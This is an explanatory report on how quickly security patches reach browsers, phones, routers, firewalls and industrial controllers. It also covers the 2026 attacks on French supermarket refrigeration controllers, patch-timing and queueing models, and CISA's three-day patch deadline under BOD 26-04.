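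Google still says that Chrome fixes typically take weeks to get from the main code to the version most people use. Developers can release a patch in a day or two by copying the fix into the current version, which they do for more serious flaws. Other fixes wait for a later version, and Google's *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* says that each version goes into public testing three weeks before its full release. More frequent releases do not shorten those three weeks.

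Most users seem to install a browser update fairly soon after it comes out. GitHub's *How we think about browsers* (2022) found that more than 70% of requests to its website came from the latest release of a browser and 18% from the one before. Fewer than 1% came from a browser three releases behind. Chrome and Firefox then released a new version every four weeks, so nearly nine in ten requests came from a browser less than about a month out of date. GitHub's visitors are mostly programmers, who may update sooner than other people, and the figures count requests rather than browsers. They also cannot show whether a user took three days or three weeks to install a security fix.

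### iPhones

Apple writes the iPhone's software and sends updates directly to users. It publishes how many devices have moved to the latest major version, based on those that used the App Store on a given day. The table shows the share of iPhones that did not yet have iOS 26 on February 12, 150 days after its release (9to5Mac, *Are people updating to iOS 26?*, 2026), and on June 7, 265 days after (MacRumors, *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC*, 2026).

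| | Day 150 | Day 265 |
|---|---|---|
| iPhones introduced in the last four years | 26% | 14% |
| All iPhones | 34% | 21% |

At that pace, the share of all iPhones without iOS 26 would have needed about another six months to fall below 10%. Some of the improvement came from people buying new phones with iOS 26 already installed.

However, this is a poor measure of how quickly iPhones get security patches. A phone with iOS 26 may lack the latest small update, while one with iOS 18 may still be getting security fixes from Apple. People also seem more willing to install a small fix than a new version that changes how their phone looks and works. On Android in 2019, about 85% of phones had a security update 20 days after its release. Among Google phones that eventually moved to a new major version, only about 55% had done so within 20 days of its release. The iPhone figures therefore probably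 make security patching look slower than it is. Still, some iPhones are far behind. iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall [Chart]* (2026) reports that 7% of iPhones were running something older than iOS 18 in June. The true share is probably higher, because the figure excludes phones whose owners never open the App Store.

### Android: from Google to the user

An Android update usually passes through several companies. Google publishes a monthly bulletin with fixes for Android itself, and chip makers such as Qualcomm supply fixes for their own components. The phone maker adds these to its version of Android and tests the result on each model. A network operator that sold the phone may also test the update before approving it.

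In 2015, before Google's monthly bulletins had much effect, Thomas, Beresford and Rice used data from an app on roughly 24,000 phones to estimate that, on average, about 88% of Android devices were exposed to at least one of 11 serious known flaws. *Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, Yen and colleagues, 2020) compared Google's bulletins with 1,953 update announcements from the four largest US operators between 2015 and 2019. The phone maker and operator together took a median of 24 days to release an update after Google's bulletin.

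The update then took a median of 11 more days to appear on a phone, and 70% of phones had it within 14 days. The researchers could see a phone's software version only when its owner opened a particular social network, about every six days, so the actual delay was shorter. Most of the remaining delay probably came from staged rollouts, which seemed to last about two weeks, and owners added little. The manufacturer and operator largely determined how quickly these phones were patched, whereas on a managed Windows laptop, waiting for a restart can account for half the delay.

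The 24-day figure applies to phones that get monthly updates. *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024) collected 367,000 update records for 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. Makers often move a phone to quarterly or twice-yearly updates as it ages, and the delay then rises to 41 or 63 days. Part of the reason is that Samsung, for example, has to prepare about 20,000 variants of each update to cover every combination of model, country and operator. Some makers have become faster. Xiaomi's average delay fell from 163 days in December 2018 to 25 in 2023.

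Google has tried to take the other companies out of the process. It redesigned Android to separate the parts specific to a phone's hardware from the rest. Jones and colleagues found an average delay of 19 days on phones with the new design, compared with 26 days on other phones. Google can also update 25 components directly through its app store.

Flaws in phone chips take longer to fix. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy, 2024) measured the time from a chip maker announcing a flaw to the phone maker releasing an update. A quarter of the affected phone models had an update within 44 days, half within 71 days and 95% within 266 days. The last model typically got the same fix six months after the first, and an attacker could study the first phone's update to learn how to attack the rest.

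These figures cover only flaws that phone makers said they had fixed. About 41% of the chip flaws never appeared in any phone maker's list of changes. Some makers may have fixed them without saying so, but phone owners have no way to find out. The 71-day figure leaves out every flaw that nobody fixed, as do the medians in company data that count only closed cases.

Google's Pixel phones do best in the data of Acar and colleagues, with monthly updates and no delay after each Google bulletin. One author works at Google, which is a possible source of bias, but a bigger limitation is that the delay is counted from the bulletin. Android is built on the Linux kernel, and a fix often appears in Linux long before it appears in a Google bulletin, if it ever does.

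In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) measured how long Linux fixes took to reach Android phones, using 17 flaws that they had shown an ordinary app could exploit. Google took a median of 21.5 days to copy a fix into the shared kernel code that phone makers use, when it did so. Fixes reached the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 a median of 181 days after the original Linux fix. That median covers only eight combinations of flaw and phone. Another nine were still unfixed when the study ended, a median of 154 days after the Linux fix.

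A phone can install every update its maker offers and still have a flaw that became public months earlier, because Google keeps many dated copies of the kernel code and adds only selected fixes to each. For one flaw, a corrected copy was available on July 1, 2026, but the Pixel 10 still used an older one on September 15, after three firmware releases and two kernel updates. Fixes for well-known flaws took a median of 96 days to get from the corrected kernel code to a Pixel, compared with 161 days for the others.

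These delays can save attackers the work of finding new flaws. In a review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2022, quoted by OSnews, Google wrote that known Android flaws could "function as 0-days" because users had no patch to install.

### Phones that no longer get updates

Within about two weeks of a patch's release, all but 10% of managed Windows laptops have installed it. Browsers that restart regularly can reach that level within days, while Android phones that still get updates take from about a month to most of a year. Android phones as a whole may never reach it, because so many are no longer supported.

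How long support lasts depends on the maker. These averages come from Acar and colleagues:

| Maker | Security updates per device | Time from first to last update |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 16.5 | 757 days |
| Oppo | 8 | 583 days |
| Xiaomi | 3 | 170 days |

The true periods are longer, because many of the phones were still getting updates when the data ended in 2022 and 2023. Xiaomi's figure looks especially low, and its history came from a third-party archive that may have missed some updates. Google guaranteed three years of monthly updates for its phones at the time. Google and Samsung have since promised seven years for new flagship phones, but those promises do not cover older or cheaper models.

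Acar and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion Android devices no longer received security patches in 2020, and they put the number of active devices at over three billion. The share that never gets patched is therefore probably around a third, though the two figures come from different years. If a new flaw affected every Android phone, patching half of all phones would then take twice as long as patching half of the supported ones. Some flaws don't affect old phones because they are in code written later.

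But flaws accumulate without updates. Three months after its last update, the average phone in the study had 76 known vulnerabilities, and after two years it had 382, about 50 of them critical. Roughly 27% could be exploited over a network. The study matched flaws to phones by Android version and chip, so it probably counted some that an attacker could not use on a particular model. It also found few new critical flaws after the second year. Old phones may have had fewer critical flaws left to find, or Google and the chip makers may have stopped checking whether new flaws affected old versions.

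A phone can also miss updates while its maker still lists it as supported. Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold3 was on the company's list for monthly updates, but the versions for four US operators or regions had received none for almost ten months. By then, Google had published fixes for 142 vulnerabilities that these phones still had, six of them critical.

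## How fast routers and industrial equipment are patched

Most phones notify their owners of updates, but a home router has no screen, and many owners never open its settings page after the first day. Staff who manage the controllers for freezers, pumps and production lines may know about an update but be unable to stop the equipment to install it. Many devices in both groups never get the patch, so the share still unpatched when the survival curve flattens matters more than the half-life.

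### How a home router gets an update

A router runs on firmware, which is software built into the device. The maker usually publishes a fix as a complete new firmware version, and the router has to restart to use it. Some newer routers download new versions automatically. An internet provider can also install them remotely on its customers' routers through a management system called TR-069. Otherwise the owner has to log in to the router, look for a new version and install it.

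Trend Micro's *VPNFilter Two Years Later* explains that people log in once to set up a router and do not log in again unless they have a serious problem. VPNFilter is malicious software that infected more than half a million cheap routers in 2018. Two years later, it was still among the malware families Trend Micro found most often on such devices.

Internet providers do not always install router updates for their customers. *Watching the Weak Link into Your Home* (2020) monitored TR-069 remote-management traffic at ten households in Western Europe for a year. Makers released new firmware for three of the nine router models, but the researchers never saw any of the five providers install it. Two owners updated their routers by hand, after 4 and 20 days. A third router was still unpatched ten months later, and a fourth was out of date throughout the study. The households were recruited through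 personal contacts, and ten are too few to estimate how common this is.

Much of the delay occurs before owners have a patch to install. Router makers, like the camera maker in the wolfSSL example, build their firmware from other people's code. *AutoFirm* (2024), a survey of firmware for routers, cameras and other connected devices, found that manufacturers took an average of 1.34 years to update a vulnerable library. *CROSSCON* (2024) cites an analysis of 1.06 million connected devices, which found that their installed firmware was 19.2 months old on average. Some owners may have had old firmware because the maker hadn't released anything newer.

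### MikroTik routers since 2018

Researchers have followed routers made by MikroTik, a Latvian company, through several flaws. MikroTik sells cheap routers to homes, offices and internet providers. *Characterising attacks targeting low-cost routers* (Ceron, Scholten and colleagues, 2020) found MikroTik devices at 4.7 million internet addresses in scans from one month in 2019. That overstates the number of routers, since some changed address during the month. Eight of the ten countries with the most addresses were emerging economies, led by Brazil and China.

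In April 2018, MikroTik patched a flaw in Winbox, its administration tool, that let anyone read files on a router without logging in. Attackers used the flaw to steal administrators' passwords. In October, Tenable's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities* estimated that nearly 70% of the routers it could identify were still unpatched. The Chinese research group 360 Netlab counted 370,000 unpatched routers out of 1.2 million that year, or 31%, according to Packet Storm's *Thousands of MikroTik routers are snooping on user traffic*. The two counts probably covered different routers.

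| Flaw | When researchers checked | Routers still unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| Winbox flaw, patched April 2018 | Later in 2018 | 31% to nearly 70% |
| A flaw found in early 2019 | 10 months after discovery | More than 50% |
| Several flaws, patched October 2019 | Just over a month after the patch | 85% |
| A flaw that drew wide attention in 2023 | About two weeks later | Almost 50% |

The two middle rows come from The Daily Swig, a security news site, which interviewed the Tenable researcher Jacob Baines. He expected 50% to 60% of routers to have the October 2019 patch after a year. MikroTik told the site that it could do little more to push upgrades short of "knocking on doors". For the 2023 flaw, Censys' *MikroTik RouterOS CVE-2023-30799* counted nearly 450,000 settings pages that ran on vulnerable versions and that anyone on the internet could open.

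Dark Reading's *Lack of Patching Leaves 300,000 Routers at Risk for Attack* reports that in 2021 the security company Eclypsium still found about 300,000 MikroTik routers vulnerable to at least one of four flaws from 2018 and 2019. MikroTik warned that upgrading alone would not protect a router if an attacker had taken its password in 2018. The owner also had to change the password, check the firewall and look for scripts the attacker had left behind.

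Attackers were still exploiting these old flaws well after the patches came out. Ceron and colleagues ran decoy MikroTik routers for 120 days with firmware that lacked most of the recent critical fixes. Attackers set up more than 3,000 tunnels on them to eavesdrop on traffic and used them to mine cryptocurrency.

### Company firewalls and VPN gateways

Companies connect their networks to the internet through edge devices, which include firewalls, routers and VPN gateways (the machines that let staff log in from outside). An attacker who takes over an edge device can watch traffic and move on to the computers behind it. Tenable (2025) reports that VPN and edge devices accounted for 22% of the breaches involving a known vulnerability in Verizon's 2025 report, up from 3% a year earlier.

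According to the same report, as covered in TechRepublic's *Verizon's Data Breach Report Findings*, companies fully fixed about 54% of edge-device flaws between November 2023 and October 2024, and the median time was 32 days. Fisher (2025), in *Postcards From the Edge*, sees some reason for optimism because that share is higher than the 38% of KEV flaws that companies fully fixed overall. Security teams evidently gave edge devices priority.

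Like Verizon's later 43-day median, the 32-day median presumably covers only fully fixed flaws, which would mean that just 27% of all the edge flaws had a full fix by day 32. *Decoding the digital battlefield*, a post on the personal blog ogwilliam, reports from Verizon's data that 9 of the 17 flaws were in the KEV catalogue of exploited flaws on or before the day their CVE records appeared. It also reports that companies left 30% of the edge flaws completely unfixed. A company with a single firewall has either patched it or not, so partial fixes are less common on edge devices than for a flaw on 400 laptops.

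These figures are about two years old. The following year, companies did worse at patching KEV flaws in general, so 54% may be too high for 2026.

Some owners do not know they have the device. In May 2023, attackers used a flaw in Zyxel firewalls to target Danish energy companies. CircleID's *Denmark encounters largest cyber attack on its critical infrastructure to date* (2023) reports that they targeted 16 organisations on May 11 and broke into 11 of them immediately. Some of the companies had skipped the update because it cost extra, and others did not know their network contained a Zyxel firewall. SektorCERT, which monitors Danish infrastructure for attacks, had sent out warnings, but these were easy to ignore for companies that thought they had no Zyxel firewalls.

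### When support ends

Manufacturers eventually stop writing updates for a model, but shops may keep selling it. *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (2021) describes a D-Link router, the DIR-818LW, whose support ended in 2017. The researchers bought one on Amazon in 2020, and it came with the model's original firmware, which lacked the fix for a flaw that let outsiders read information without permission. A later version included the fix, but the two newest firmware files would not install on the router. One of those files was identical to the file for a different hardware version of the same model.

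Once a device's support ends, replacing it is the only lasting fix for a new flaw. In February 2026, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02 required US civilian agencies to replace unsupported edge devices. The reason, according to a fact sheet from the FBI and its American and British partners, is that hackers working for foreign governments use these devices to enter networks, stay there and steal data. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* lists most of the directive's steps, and Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices* adds the last one.

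| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update devices that still have a supported version, unless this would disrupt essential work |
| May 2026 | List all devices on CISA's end-of-support list |
| February 2027 | Remove devices whose support had already ended |
| August 2027 | Replace all the unsupported devices they have identified |
| February 2028 | Have a continuous process for finding such devices |

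The directive also covers equipment that contractors manage or host for an agency, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* explains. But the directive does not bind private companies, state governments or households, which own most of the world's routers. Until February 2027, a compliant agency can keep a device that lost support years ago, and a flaw found in it before then will probably never get a patch.

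### Why controllers run for years on the same firmware

Factories, power stations and large buildings depend on industrial control systems. The basic component is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a computer that reads sensors and operates motors, valves or heaters. Installing new firmware on a PLC normally interrupts the process it controls. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains that operators usually wait for a scheduled production outage. At a plant that shuts down once a year, a patch released on a random day waits six months on average. If the engineers have not finished testing it by then, it waits another year.

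Some controllers have a safety function, such as shutting off a boiler before the pressure gets too high. Safety certification generally applies to a particular combination of hardware and firmware, so new firmware may need another review. In *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems*, Parsons argues that security staff should decide on patches with the plant's engineers rather than copy the monthly routine of office IT.

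The owner often cannot patch the equipment alone. Only the manufacturer can produce the firmware, and the company that installed the system may have to approve or carry out the update. Changing suppliers is expensive because the hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, according to *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026). *ICSPatch* (2022) proposes a way to repair a controller's program while it is running. The method addresses flaws in the program an engineer writes for a particular plant, so fixing flaws in the manufacturer's firmware would still require an outage.

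### Measured patching of industrial equipment

Wang and colleagues followed more than 100,000 control devices reachable from the internet. Fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. If owners had patched 30% of the remaining unpatched devices every 60 days, half of all the devices would have had the patch after about four months and 90% after 13 months.

A longer study suggests that they did not. *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) used old scan results to follow more than 10,000 exposed devices between December 2015 and March 2020. Siemens and Allen-Bradley controllers report a serial number and a firmware version to anyone who queries them. Tridium controllers, which run heating, lighting and other building systems, report no serial number, so the researchers identified each one by the name its owner had given it.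 The table shows the share of devices on which they saw at least one firmware update, and the share that owners replaced.

| Maker | Updated at least once | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Allen-Bradley | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Tridium | 22–30% | 5.7% |

Dodson and colleagues suggest that building controllers do better because one contractor often maintains the whole system and can test an update on all of it. A contract for a PLC may cover only one machine, leaving nobody responsible for checking how an update affects the rest of the plant. Even so, more than 70% of the Tridium devices in one of the two data sources ran firmware with a critical flaw that would give an attacker full control.

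Some devices were observed only briefly, which makes patching look rarer than it was. About 63% of the Allen-Bradley controllers were observed for more than a year. Even if every update had been to one of those controllers, fewer than 3% of them would have been updated.

The results are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' upper limit of 30%. The mix of products may explain part of the difference, since building controllers get updates far more often than PLCs. Tracking devices by serial number also avoids mistaking device turnover for patching. The lower figures are therefore the better guide for PLCs.

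Recent scans mostly count exposed devices without checking whether they are patched. Umbelino, writing for Bitsight, found about 180,000 addresses a month in 2025 that responded to one of 15 industrial protocols, and the number changed little over the year. Such totals are rough. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* examined 4,131 addresses that identified themselves as equipment from Rockwell, which makes Allen-Bradley controllers. About a third were mobile modems with the controller behind them. Removing two groups of decoys cut the apparent number of one controller model by more than a third.

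Danfoss, a Danish company, patched three flaws in its newer supermarket refrigeration controllers in March and August 2025. Poireault (2026), in *France*, reports Censys scans from October 11, 2026, about 14 months after the last patch. In France, 74% of the exposed Danfoss control panels still ran a version older than the one that fixes all three flaws. The share was 81% in Poland, 80% in Romania and 76% in Belgium. These shares may include older models that Danfoss no longer updates.

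### How many devices never get the patch

These are rough estimates of the never-patched share among devices that attackers can reach from the internet.

| Devices | Never-patched share | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Routers that the owner must update by hand | 40–50% | Weak, and based on one brand |
| Company firewalls and VPN gateways | 10–30% | Weak |
| Building and refrigeration controllers | 30–70% | Weak, but almost certainly above 10% |
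| PLCs | About 80% | Firm that most go unpatched for years, weak on the exact share |

The router estimate comes from fitting the formula with a never-patched share to the MikroTik figures. A curve that passes through 85% unpatched after 35 days and 50% after 300 days levels off at about 47%, and it falls by less than two percentage points in the second year after a patch is released. The two points come from different flaws, and a more publicized flaw might be patched on more routers. The estimate does not apply to routers that update themselves, which should be patched much more often, so the unpatched share for all home routers is probably lower.

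The estimated share of edge-device flaws still unpatched after a year ranges from about 9% to 30%. The upper figure is the share that companies had not fixed in Verizon's data. It may be too high, because some of those flaws became known late in the year and owners may have patched them afterwards. The lower figure comes from Qualys's records, which cover all kinds of company machines. Companies without scanners probably leave more flaws unpatched, so the true share could also exceed 30%.

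Four years is too short to show what happens over a controller's 25-year life. If each PLC had a 1% chance per year of receiving its first update, 78% would still never have had one after 25 years. Among building controllers, 70% to 78% had no update in Dodson and colleagues' data, close to the 74% for Danfoss in France. The range in the table extends down to 30% because some of those owners will eventually install an update.

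The controller figures cover only devices connected directly to the internet. Controllers behind a firewall may have more careful owners, but Dodson and colleagues expect similar delays there because updating them requires the same contractors and testing.

For years, few criminals took advantage of these devices. In a year of data from 120 industrial decoys, Dodson and colleagues found about 1,000 attempts to change how equipment behaved, and all but nine came from ordinary malware that infects any device it can. Industrial equipment varies widely, and few criminals knew how to attack it. Dodson and colleagues warned that this could change quickly with "a high-capability tool placed in the hands of low-capability adversaries". An AI model that can write exploits for unfamiliar controllers fits that description. More than 60% of the devices they tracked also stayed at the same address for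 years, so an attacker could list targets long before having a way to attack them.

### Taking devices off the internet

On October 11, 2026, attackers struck refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets. Food spoiled and in some cases fires broke out, according to *Frostbitten in France* (Ellzey, 2026). Danfoss confirmed that its equipment was among the targets. Most of the affected controllers were older models without security updates or newer ones with outdated firmware.

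The French government's computer emergency team issued an alert the next day. According to IntelFusions' *France warns of mass hacks of Danfoss store controllers* (2026), the team advised disconnecting the controllers from the internet or restricting who can reach them. It also advised anyone who suspected a break-in to reset the device, install all patches, change the passwords and set it up again from scratch.

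Owners disconnected the exposed control panels quickly. Poireault reports that Censys found 1,825 of them in France on October 11, 1,781 the next day and 537 on October 14, a fall of 71% in three days. Hardly anyone seems to have installed the patch. Updating would have raised the share of panels with fixed firmware, but the number with vulnerable firmware fell from roughly 1,350 to about 400, and the number with fixed firmware also fell by about 70%.

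This drop was much faster than any measured patching of industrial equipment, and comparable to the patching of popular websites in the first days after Heartbleed. Some of the missing controllers may have gone offline because of the attack. Bitsight's *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks* (2026) also reports that decoys inflated the counts of exposed Danfoss devices. Since nobody had reason to disconnect the decoys, the number of real controllers exposed may have fallen by more than 71%.

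Outside France, the number of exposed panels fell 17% over three days, from 1,166 to 966. Owners there had the same equipment and access to the same news, but their own shops had not been attacked. Exposure falls even more slowly without a nearby attack. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) tracked four industrial products that hackers had targeted before. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the number of exposed devices fell by 3% for Unitronics controllers, 7% for Tridium's, 13% for Red Lion's and 31% for Orpak SiteOmat, a fuel-station system. In early November, Lake's *European Refrigeration Controller Exposure* (2026) described a second wave of attacks on refrigeration controllers as the number online continued to fall.

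Unlike patching, disconnecting a device blocks remote attacks through flaws that nobody has reported yet, and it works for models that no longer get updates. Many industrial protocols do not require a password, so disconnecting a controller that uses such a protocol protects it more than any patch. While it is connected, anyone who can reach it can send it commands, even if its firmware is up to date.

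Taking a shop's freezer controller off the internet doesn't remove the flaw. An attacker who gets into the shop's network some other way can still use it, and so can anyone on the internet if a technician reconnects the controller to check temperatures from home. Shops connected these controllers so that service staff could monitor the freezers remotely, and they lose that ability unless they set up a protected connection.

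Routers and VPN gateways have to stay online to work, but their owners can block internet access to the settings page, which would have stopped outsiders from using the Winbox flaw. This does not help with a flaw in the part of a VPN gateway that handles logins, because staff working from home need to reach that part from the internet.

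## Why installing fixes is slow and what has made it faster

French shops took most of their exposed refrigeration controllers offline within days, but hardly any installed the patch. Patching is slower than pulling a cable, which one person can do in a minute, because it usually takes several people and several steps. Most of the delay is time spent waiting for the next step.

### Where the time goes

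Before an organisation can install a patch, it has to know that it owns the software. The Danish energy companies that did not know they had Zyxel firewalls failed at this step. Staff then test the patch on spare machines, because it may break a program that relied on the old behaviour. On important systems, a manager has to approve the change, and the installation waits for scheduled downtime.

Suppose a company scans its servers once a week, tests each patch for five days, approves changes at a weekly meeting and restarts its servers once a month. On average, a patch waits three and a half days for the scan, three and a half for the meeting and 15 for the restart. Testing brings the total to 27 days, although installing the patch may take less than an hour. Hiring more people would shorten only the testing, while restarting the servers every week would save more than 11 days.

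Staff also have their own reasons to wait. In *Microsoft and Security*, the security researcher Adam Shostack remarked that administrators remember the bad patches and forget the ones that worked. He said in a talk on patching that companies judge their IT departments on uptime and their security teams on break-ins. The IT department usually installs the patches, and it gets blamed if one stops the payroll system.

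On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, a large security company whose software runs on many office computers, released the best-known faulty update of recent years. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines that already had it crashed before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

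The update was a data file that told the software which attacks to look for, not a security patch, and CrowdStrike sent it to all its customers at once. Some of them had set the software to stay on an older version so that others would run into any problems first, but that setting did not cover data files. The outage is therefore a better argument for releasing updates in stages than for holding patches back for weeks. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of machines and watched them for an hour, it would probably have caught the fault before sending it to the rest.

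### The best moment to patch

Waiting can still be sensible while other people test the patch. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold, Shostack and colleagues, 2002) calculates how long to wait.

They compare two expected costs. Installing a patch costs some staff time, plus the cost of recovering from a bad patch multiplied by the chance that this one is bad. Leaving it out costs whatever a break-in would cost, multiplied by the chance of one. The first chance falls over time, as other users install the patch and report problems. The second rises as more attackers obtain an exploit. If the staff time is negligible and a break-in costs C times as much as a bad patch, the rule is to install the patch as soon as

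p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t)

where t is the number of days since the patch came out.

To estimate p_fail, the researchers went through 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Of these, 112 had patches, and the makers later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. Half of the 20 problems came to light within about 17 days. The chance of a breach varies too much from site to site for a general estimate, so the researchers suggested, as a rule of thumb, installing patches after 10 or 30 days, because the discovery of bad patches slowed noticeably at both points.

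In a hypothetical example, a break-in costs three times as much as a bad patch, and the chance that attackers have broken into an unpatched server rises by 0.2 percentage points a day. By day 18 that chance is 3.6%, or 10.8% when tripled to reflect the higher cost. About 9% of patches have unnoticed faults at that point, so the best time to patch under the rule is some time in the third week. If attackers work ten times as fast, the tripled risk reaches 18% on day 3, and the best time to patch is by then.

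The rule can recommend waiting too long. Total risk is not always lowest when the two risks are equal, although Beattie and colleagues say it is. In the slower version of the example, waiting until day 18 cuts the risk from a bad patch from 18% to 9% but adds an attack risk that counts as 10.8%. The total is 19.8%, compared with 18% for installing the patch on the day it comes out. Waiting another day is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected harm from a bad patch by more than it increases the expected harm from an attack.

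The 18% figure is also a weak guide to patches in 2026. It is 25 years old, and it counts some patches that did little harm. Microsoft revised one after six months because it conflicted with a large Windows update released four months after the patch. The patch was harmless until then, but the study counted it as bad for all six months.

Faster attacks make it best to install a patch sooner, whatever the exact numbers. If attackers can build an exploit on the day a patch appears, as Silvanovich assumes, the owner of an exposed web server gains little by waiting even a week. Owners can wait longer to patch an internal machine that few attackers can reach, or a system whose failure would do more damage than a break-in, such as the controller of a chemical plant.

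Waiting to install a fix also works only if others install it first. Beattie and colleagues say in a footnote that their advice to wait would become much less effective if everyone followed it. A staged rollout solves this problem because the software maker chooses who gets the update first, and a serious fault can be found within hours.

### Patching as a queue

Even an organisation that wants to patch at once may not have enough staff. Suppose a team can install 110 patches a week and 100 new ones arrive. If the patches arrive at random and some take longer than others, the simplest queueing formula gives the average time from arrival to installation as

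1 / (capacity − arrivals)

or a tenth of a week, about 17 hours. If arrivals rise to 109 a week, the average becomes a full week. A team that looks only slightly busier than before can therefore become ten times slower.

When arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog keeps growing. At 150 arrivals a week, it grows by 40 a week and reaches 1,040 after half a year. Increases of this size have occurred. By November 27, CISA had added 324 flaws to the KEV catalogue in 2026, up 45% on 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

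Now suppose that 10 of the 150 weekly patches fix dangerous flaws, and the team installs those first. The table shows how long a patch that arrives after half a year will wait to be installed.

| | In order of arrival | Dangerous flaws first |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Wait for a dangerous flaw | 9.5 weeks | Less than a week |
| Wait for any other flaw | 9.5 weeks | 10.4 weeks |

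The backlog is the same size in both cases because the team does the same amount of work. Putting the dangerous flaws first gets them fixed more than eight weeks sooner and delays the others by only one week, because so few flaws are dangerous. This stops working if there are more dangerous flaws than the team can fix. If AI lets attackers exploit 120 of the 150 flaws instead of 10, the backlog of dangerous flaws grows by 10 a week.

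Deciding which fixes to install first also takes work, because someone has to judge which flaws are dangerous. In the summer of 2026, the US government tried to create a formula for making that judgment.

### CISA's three-day deadline

CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix flaws through binding operational directives. BOD 19-02, from 2019, gave them 15 days for critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days for high-severity ones. BOD 22-01, from 2021, created the KEV catalogue and generally allowed two weeks for newer flaws and six months for older ones. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that they faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

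BOD 26-04 replaced both on June 10, 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, each deadline now depends on four yes-or-no questions: whether the system is exposed, whether the vulnerability is on the KEV list, whether an attack can be automated, and whether it would give the attacker total control of the machine. Partial control does not count as high risk.

The answers can combine in 16 ways. According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, Chris Butera of CISA said that a flaw must be fixed within three days if at least three of the answers point to high risk, which covers five of the 16 combinations. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes a slightly different three-day group, which includes every KEV flaw that gives total control, even on an internal machine where the attack cannot be automated.

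| Deadline | Typical case | Share of flaws at one large agency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | An exposed server with a KEV flaw that attackers can exploit automatically | 1% |
| 14 days | An internal machine with a KEV flaw that gives partial control and resists automation | Under 40%, together with the 60-day group |
| 60 days | An internal machine with an unlisted flaw that attackers can automate for partial control | See above |
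| Next major upgrade | An internal machine with a flaw that meets none of the four criteria | Over 60% |

In the queue example, deferring 60% of the patches would leave 60 a week for a team that can handle 110. Deferring patches reduces the total work, unlike ranking them, because one scheduled upgrade can replace many separate patches. But the deferred flaws stay open until the upgrade, and an attacker who has entered the network some other way can use them. Old machines with no upgrade planned may never get the fixes.

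For the most dangerous combination, agencies also have to check whether someone has already broken in. CISA's guidance says to save the machine's memory before patching, since a restart would erase traces of any intruder. Staff should collect that evidence and install the patch within 24 hours of the KEV listing, then report their findings within 72 hours.

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reported that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet three-day deadlines and expected such deadlines to be frequent. He was right about the frequency, at least for exploited flaws. ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026) reported that four of the five new KEV entries in the directive's first week got three days. The fifth, a Cisco flaw that an attacker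 could use only after logging in, got two weeks. Of the 17 latest deadlines in 0dayNews' list of December 5, 11 allowed three days. The 1% figure is low because it covers all of an agency's flaws, most of which nobody has exploited.

The three days include weekends and holidays. CISA listed several flaws on November 25, the day before Thanksgiving, and set a deadline of that Saturday. It added three more on Friday, December 4, with a deadline of Monday.

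Butera said CISA had discussed the timetable with some agencies beforehand and chose three days over 24 hours because it believed they could manage it. Company data suggest the deadline will be hard to meet. Among Qualys's customers, 68% of KEV instances were still open a week after the listing in 2024–25. Even Windows Autopatch, on its usual schedule, doesn't force the restart until day 11. An agency would have to tighten that schedule to meet the deadline on its laptops, and its exposed servers are harder to patch.

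Lawyers at Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and pointed out that agencies may lack the information to answer the four questions. CISA publishes ratings for automation and control, but these covered only 45.8% of CVE entries in June, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing ratings. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal use, deals with the gap by telling providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise.

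Agencies do not have to meet the new timelines until December 7, 2026, so there are no compliance results yet. Cloud providers have a stronger incentive to comply than agencies did under BOD 22-01, because FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any provider not following its new patching rules after March 7, 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026).

Meeting the deadline would still leave attackers more than three days, because the deadline is counted from when CISA lists a flaw or the agency finds it on a machine, whichever comes first. CISA gave agencies until October 29 to address the PHP2Shell flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). That was eight days after the patches came out and 12 days after the first known attempt to use the flaws. Attackers can have much longer. CISA listed three Danfoss flaws on November 25, more than six weeks after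 the attacks on French supermarkets.

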